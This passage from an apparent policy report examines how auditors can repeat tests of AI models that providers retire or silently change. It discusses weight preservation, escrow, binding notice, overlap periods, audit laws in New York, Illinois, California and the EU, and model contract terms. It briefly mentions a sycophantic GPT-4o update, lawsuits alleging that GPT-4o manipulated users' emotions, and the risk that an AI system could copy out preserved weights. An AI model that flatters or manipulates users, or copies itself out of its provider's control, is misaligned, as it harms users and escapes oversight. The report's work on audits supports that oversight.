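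Many more studies now depend on models that a company can withdraw. Commercial services made up 77.7 per cent of the language models cited in the biomedical papers examined by *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026).

Anthropic has made the clearest commitment to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. The report may be useful background, but an auditor can't use it to find out how often the model refused requests.

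A provider can preserve a model's weights without giving anyone access to them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, with API access on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company means to grant such requests liberally, but does not commit to doing the same for other models. Anthropic retired seven more models by the end of November. An auditor who started with Opus 3 may still be able to run an overlap, but one who started with Sonnet 4.5 can do so only if Anthropic makes it available again.

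Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* in November 2025 that he had seen nothing comparable to Anthropic's commitment from other AI companies. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise publicly not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not replied by 11 October. OpenAI may still have the weights and may intend to keep them, but without a commitment, auditors can't schedule later rounds that depend on them.

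Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes such models as never really retiring. DeepSeek had published the weights of V3.1, so anyone with enough hardware could run it after Together AI withdrew it. Facchini could have tested it that way, but that would have tested a new installation, with different software and perhaps different settings from Together AI's.

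### What to keep besides the weights

An archive that contains only weights can't reproduce the service people used. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of unsupported claims by two language models, treats the exact model, the software that runs it, the prompt format and the requests as part of its result. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes saved speech recognition model files that contain the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) but still need a compatible version of the software to run.

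For a hosted chatbot, the list is longer:

| What to keep | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer and prompt format | The model expects its input in the form used during training |
| Serving software and numerical precision | Different rounding can change borderline answers |
| System prompt, tools and memory rules | They shape the app's answers before the user's question arrives |
| Filters and their thresholds | A new filter can change refusals while the weights stay the same, as with Fable 5 |
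| Default settings | An auditor may never have set the temperature or the amount of reasoning |
| Routing rules | They determine which requests go to another model |
| Search results, where the system used them | The web will have changed by the time of the next test |
| Dated sample answers | They show whether the restored system behaves like the original |

Repeating an audit can also require the old interface. An auditor who tested Opus 3 at temperature zero would need an API version from before Anthropic removed that setting.

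An archive also has to track changes to the service, not only new model names. GPT-4o kept its name through the sycophantic update of April 2025, so an archive with one copy per name could easily miss the version that mattered most. OpenAI's fingerprint codes change so often that keeping a copy of every configuration would be impractical. A more manageable rule would be to make a new record whenever the weights, system prompt, filters or routing rules change.

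### Placing a copy with a trusted body

Auditors could use escrow, in which the provider deposits a copy of the old system with an independent body under agreed conditions, instead of relying on the provider to keep and run it. Businesses already do this with software source code in case a supplier fails. For AI models, escrow would fill a gap in Anthropic's promise, which lasts only as long as the company does.

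A workable arrangement could have four steps:

1. Before retirement, the provider deposits the weights and the other components, and publishes a hash of each file.
2. While the live service is still running, the independent body sends the same questions to the service and to the deposited copy.
3. If their answers differ by more than two sets of answers from the live service normally do, the provider finds and adds whatever is missing.
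4. Afterwards, the body runs the copy on isolated machines. Approved auditors can send questions and keep the answers, but they never receive the weights.

The comparison in the second step is essential, and it can only be done while the live service is still running. Without it, an auditor who discovered years later that the archive lacked a filter could not tell how much that affected the answers.

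The cost of keeping an old system available to auditors depends mostly on how often it runs. Anthropic calls preserving weights a "small and low-cost first step", but says that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. An archive for auditors doesn't have to run all year, and two days of testing a year would use about half a per cent of the machine time of a permanent service. Engineers would still have to keep old software working on newer hardware, which could cost more than the computing.

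Security is a more serious objection. Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping the weights of a model that turned out to be extremely dangerous could be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Escrow would increase this risk by creating a second place to attack. For most retired models the added risk is probably modest, since newer and more capable ones are already available. But the provider should be able to delete the weights of a model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon, even if that prevents future audits of it.

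Some models are dangerous to users in more ordinary ways. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. That risk is a good reason not to offer a model to the public again, but it doesn't apply to a closed archive where auditors use simulated users. Investigators are also most likely to need the flawed versions, either to establish what they did or to check that their successors are better.

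If a provider has to delete a model, it can first collect a large, varied set of the model's answers and give them to the independent body. Future auditors could rescore those answers with better methods and ask newer models the same questions. Outside researchers should help choose the questions, because nobody can add any after the deletion.

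## Writing repeat audits into law and contracts

Escrow, overlap runs and research exceptions all need the provider's consent. A law or contract could make them mandatory. Several laws already require audits or disclosures, but none of those described here requires a company to keep the audited version available for the next auditor.

### New York City's yearly bias audit

Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may screen candidates with an automated tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, and the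 NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

New York City doesn't tie the audit to a version of the tool. Its rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), require employers to publish a "distribution date", the day they began using the tool. If the vendor later changes the model, that date can stay the same, and the rules don't require a new audit. Auditors normally use records of real applicants, and one of the city's examples lets an employer use three years of data, so a single audit can average the results of several models.

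Employers must keep only the most recent summary of results online, until six months after they last use the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 bias audits and noticed that employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. They knew of no public repository run by the city, so anyone comparing two years needs to have saved the first year's results.

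Compliance is also hard to judge. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may still have followed the law, because each employer decides whether its own tool is covered and doesn't have to disclose that decision. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

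The city has done little to resolve the uncertainty. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's enforcement agency found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' posted audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency has since agreed to most of the state auditors' recommendations.

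### Frontier laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's safety requirements, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require the auditor to test models with a fixed set of questions. A developer could pass in two consecutive years with different models, and the two reports would not show whether the second year's models were safer.

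The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the developer's own plan describes how it decides what counts as substantial. The developer must keep the full audit report, which has to describe the auditor's method, for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. However, the developer may stop the auditor from copying or keeping the materials, so next year's auditor may know the method used in the first audit but not have the evidence.

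California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says both rely on the developer's own assessments and disclosures. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These documents can help an auditor work out when a change happened, but they can't replace a baseline.

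### The EU AI Act's supply chain

The AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, on the company that offers the system. Article 72 requires that company to monitor the system throughout its lifetime, even if it runs on another company's general-purpose model. Article 25 divides responsibilities along the supply chain and requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. But Facchini observes that the general-purpose model's provider still controls the model, and that the Act does not appear to set a notice period for changing it.

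| Rule | Fixes the audited version? | Notice of changes | What a later auditor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | None | The latest summary, until six months after last use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | A public report on each new or substantially modified model | The audit report, for the model's deployment plus five years |
| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | No yearly audit | Transparency reports | The developer's published documents |
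| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No set period for the underlying model | Technical documentation, for ten years under Article 18 |

### Fixed dates or changes as the trigger

A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, because anyone can compare two dates. Its weakness is that providers don't change their models once a year. In this invented example, an employer in New York screens applicants with a hosted model:

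| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The audit finds that version A advances 50 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.90 |
| 1 March 2027 | The provider redirects the name to version B, which advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.70 |
| 1 January 2028 | The next audit is due |

For ten months, the employer uses version B while relying on an audit of version A. If 1,000 women apply each month, about 1,000 fewer advance over those ten months than would have under version A.

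Even the next audit may miss the problem if the auditor pools three years of records. Suppose each month has the same number of applicants, with 26 months from version A and ten from version B. The women's average selection rate is then (26 × 45 + 10 × 35) / 36, or 42.2 per cent, and the ratio is 0.84. The tool still appears to pass the four-fifths test, although the version in use has been well below the threshold since March. Auditors should therefore report each version's results separately.

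Facchini proposes linking re-audits to events that change a model, such as a deprecation notice. In the example, the employer would have needed a new audit in March. But this rule also fails if every change counts. If a provider changes something every week and a full audit takes three weeks, the provider will have made three more changes by the time each audit ends. Over a year, the auditor could complete 17 audits for 52 changes, and each would describe an outdated system. For the dated version of GPT-4.1, treating each new fingerprint code as a change would have meant more than two audits a day.

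The rule therefore needs a threshold. Some events should always trigger a full audit, including a replacement of the model, new weights, or a change to a filter or system prompt that governs the audited behaviour. For anything else, a short run of the audit's questions can show whether a full audit is necessary. Its results should be compared with the last full audit, not with the previous week's results. Otherwise, a refusal rate that fell by one percentage point a week could drop by 20 points without triggering an audit.

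If the threshold is too low, chance alone will trigger audits. Suppose the refusal rate is about 50 per cent and each run is statistically equivalent to 385 independent answers. Even when nothing has changed, two runs will differ by at least 5 points about one time in six, but by at least 10 points only about one time in 180. A regulator who wants to detect 5-point changes therefore needs larger runs.

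It also matters who decides whether a change is large enough. Article 43 of the AI Act already requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". But if companies make that judgement alone and in private, the result is null compliance again, because outsiders who see no new audit can't tell whether nothing important changed or the company chose not to report it. Companies should have to log every change, including those below the threshold, and the result of its short check.

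A yearly audit is still useful as a backstop for changes that nobody announced or detected. To limit the cost, the next yearly audit could be due twelve months after the most recent triggered audit.

### Naming the version in every answer

The least demanding proposal is to make providers identify the system behind each response. Facchini suggests recording the name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the configuration. This would have shown anyone who read the responses that Google had redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Illinois, which already requires incident reports to give the date and a short description of what happened, could also require them to name the version involved.

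Providers concerned that such details would reveal trade secrets could disclose a meaningless code instead, provided they keep a private register of what each code stands for and open it to regulators. As with attestation, a separate code for each component would let an auditor ignore routine maintenance.

A false label would still mislead the auditor, and attestation is the only technical way to rule that out. But a legal duty to provide the label would make false labelling punishable and stop providers from dropping the label, as OpenAI is doing with its fingerprint. This duty should be the first reform, because event-triggered audits can't work well without it.

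### Binding notice

Providers already publish notice periods, but they don't always keep to them. A statutory minimum would let auditors plan. It should give them enough time to arrange and finish an overlap run, so 90 days is reasonable and two weeks is far too short.

Advance notice suits model replacements better than changes in how a provider serves the same model. Facchini found that providers give dates for replacements and retirements but usually not for serving changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can affect outputs. Announcing every such change months ahead would be impractical, so a dated public log is enough for these changes.

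The most serious objection to binding notice is that it could delay safety fixes. A 90-day rule without exceptions would have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o update in service for three months instead of a few days. Providers should be free to make urgent fixes at once if they announce them the same day and keep the old version for auditors. Removing a safeguard should rarely count as urgent, and to discourage providers from calling every change urgent, the law could require a written reason that a regulator can review.

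### Guaranteed overlap and preserved versions

Notice that a version will be retired is of limited use if its successor becomes available only on the day the old version disappears. A guaranteed overlap would require the provider to serve both versions for a minimum period, starting when the successor becomes available. Sixty days would be enough to spread the comparison over several weeks.

Serving two large models to everyone is expensive, but the provider could move ordinary users to the new version and keep a small amount of capacity on the old one for auditors. This would also meet the safety objection, because the provider could withdraw a dangerous version from public use immediately. Of these proposals, an overlap is the most worthwhile for a before-and-after study, because it provides the one measurement that nobody can reconstruct later.

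Preserving versions for years would help auditors answer questions that nobody thought to ask during the overlap. Illinois already has a suitable retention period for audit reports, which lawmakers could also apply to the systems themselves. The number of models to preserve would grow quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The duty could therefore start with versions that a regulator has relied on or that a company has used for high-risk decisions.

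Illinois lets developers protect trade secrets by requiring auditors to work on the developers' premises. The same arrangement would suit an archived model, but a ban on copying should not cover the test questions and the model's answers, because the next auditor needs them to repeat the work. The auditor could deposit them under seal with the regulator. Illinois already exempts auditors' working papers from public-records requests once the state holds them.

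### Auditing successive models as a class

A regulator could also audit a provider's successive models with the same questions and treat the results as evidence about the whole series. This suits problems that persist across models, such as the preference for elite universities. Facchini argues that anyone who claims an old audit is still valid should have to prove it. In practice, if three models in a row showed the same bias, the regulator could presume that the fourth shares it until a test shows otherwise.

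The presumption should not work in the provider's favour. Finding three models safe doesn't establish that the fourth is safe, because a provider can change its training or filters at any time. The law would also have to define which models belong to a series, or a company could rebrand a troublesome model and start again with a clean record. A class audit is a good way to decide where to look first, but each new model still needs its own test.

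### A publicly funded panel

A public body could test widely used systems every week, much as statistical offices collect prices, whether or not a new law was expected. The main advantage is that baselines would already exist when someone needed them. Outside auditors had almost no chance to collect a baseline for Fable 5.

The computing would cost little. At Gemini 4 Carbon's standard price, a round of 4,620 calls, each with 500 input and 1,000 output tokens, costs about $102. A weekly round for each of 20 models would cost about $106,000 a year at the same price. Staff, scoring and tests of consumer apps would probably cost much more, but a panel could spread those costs across many studies that would otherwise each have to cover their own.

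Like other auditors, the panel would need sealed questions and some ordinary-looking accounts. It would also need legal protection for its testers and independence from the government of the day, especially when it measured political bias. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for mandatory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. A panel could complement this system by identifying when an auditor needs to return. The panel would not know how a particular employer or bank had configured a model, so they would still need to run their own tests.

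### Contract terms for buyers

Farley and Lansang describe an invented news site that buys a tool for adding interactive features to articles. The vendor knows that the tool tends to produce controversial polls, so it bans certain words, but it never re-tests the tool or warns the editors. The tool then adds a poll to a report of a woman's death, asking readers to guess how she died. The publisher's reputation suffers, although only the vendor knew about the problem. In 2023, a similar poll generated by Microsoft appeared beside a Guardian article.

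Legal responsibility for an audit can fall on the buyer. New York City holds the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the bias audit. If the vendor rents its model from OpenAI or Google, the employer needs contractual promises that cover both the vendor and the model provider.

Facchini found that standard contracts let customers leave but don't entitle them to a stable model. Mistral promises reasonable notice before discontinuing a service but doesn't specify how many days, and Together AI guarantees stability only if the customer's order form provides for it. Buyers with enough bargaining power should therefore put their terms in the order form or another signed agreement. Others can favour suppliers with longer notice periods, or run an open-weight model themselves if the decisions are important enough to justify the expense.

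Facchini recommends that the buyer use a fixed version, record which model answered each request, and treat a deprecation notice, redirect or changed fingerprint as a reason to re-audit. Someone on the buyer's staff should receive these notices and have the authority to suspend the system.

According to Facchini, how to write a re-audit duty into such contracts is still an open question. The terms below are a starting point for a lawyer to adapt. The notice period matches what OpenAI and Mistral already advertise for their generally available models, so the main change for them would be that the promise becomes binding.

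| Subject | Model term |
|---|---|
| Version | The supplier shall serve the version named in the order form and shall not redirect that name to another model. |
| Identification | Every response shall name the model that produced it and carry separate codes for the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software. |
| Notice | The supplier shall give six months' written notice before withdrawing the version, and 30 days' notice before any other change likely to affect the audited behaviours listed in the order form. |
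| Urgent fixes | The supplier may act at once to prevent serious harm. It shall notify the customer the same day, explain the change in writing within five working days, and keep the earlier version available for testing. |
| Overlap | The supplier shall make the old and new versions available together for at least 60 days, with rate limits high enough to complete the agreed audit on both. |
| Testing | The customer and its auditor may test the service automatically, including with the prohibited requests listed in the order form, and may publish the results. |
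| Re-audit | A replacement, or a change beyond the agreed threshold since the last full audit, triggers a new audit. The supplier shall pay for it if the supplier caused the change. |
| Records | The supplier shall keep a dated log of configuration changes for five years after the customer's last use. The customer shall keep its own requests and answers for the same period, subject to privacy law. |
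| Preserved version | The supplier shall keep each audited version for five years after withdrawing it, and shall let the customer's auditor question it under reasonable security conditions. |
| Subcontractors | The supplier shall obtain matching promises from any company whose model it uses, and shall list any it could not obtain before the customer signs. |
| Exit | If the supplier breaks these terms or the new version fails the audit, the customer may leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees. |
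| Priority | These terms override the supplier's online terms and documentation, and the supplier may change them only with the customer's signature. |
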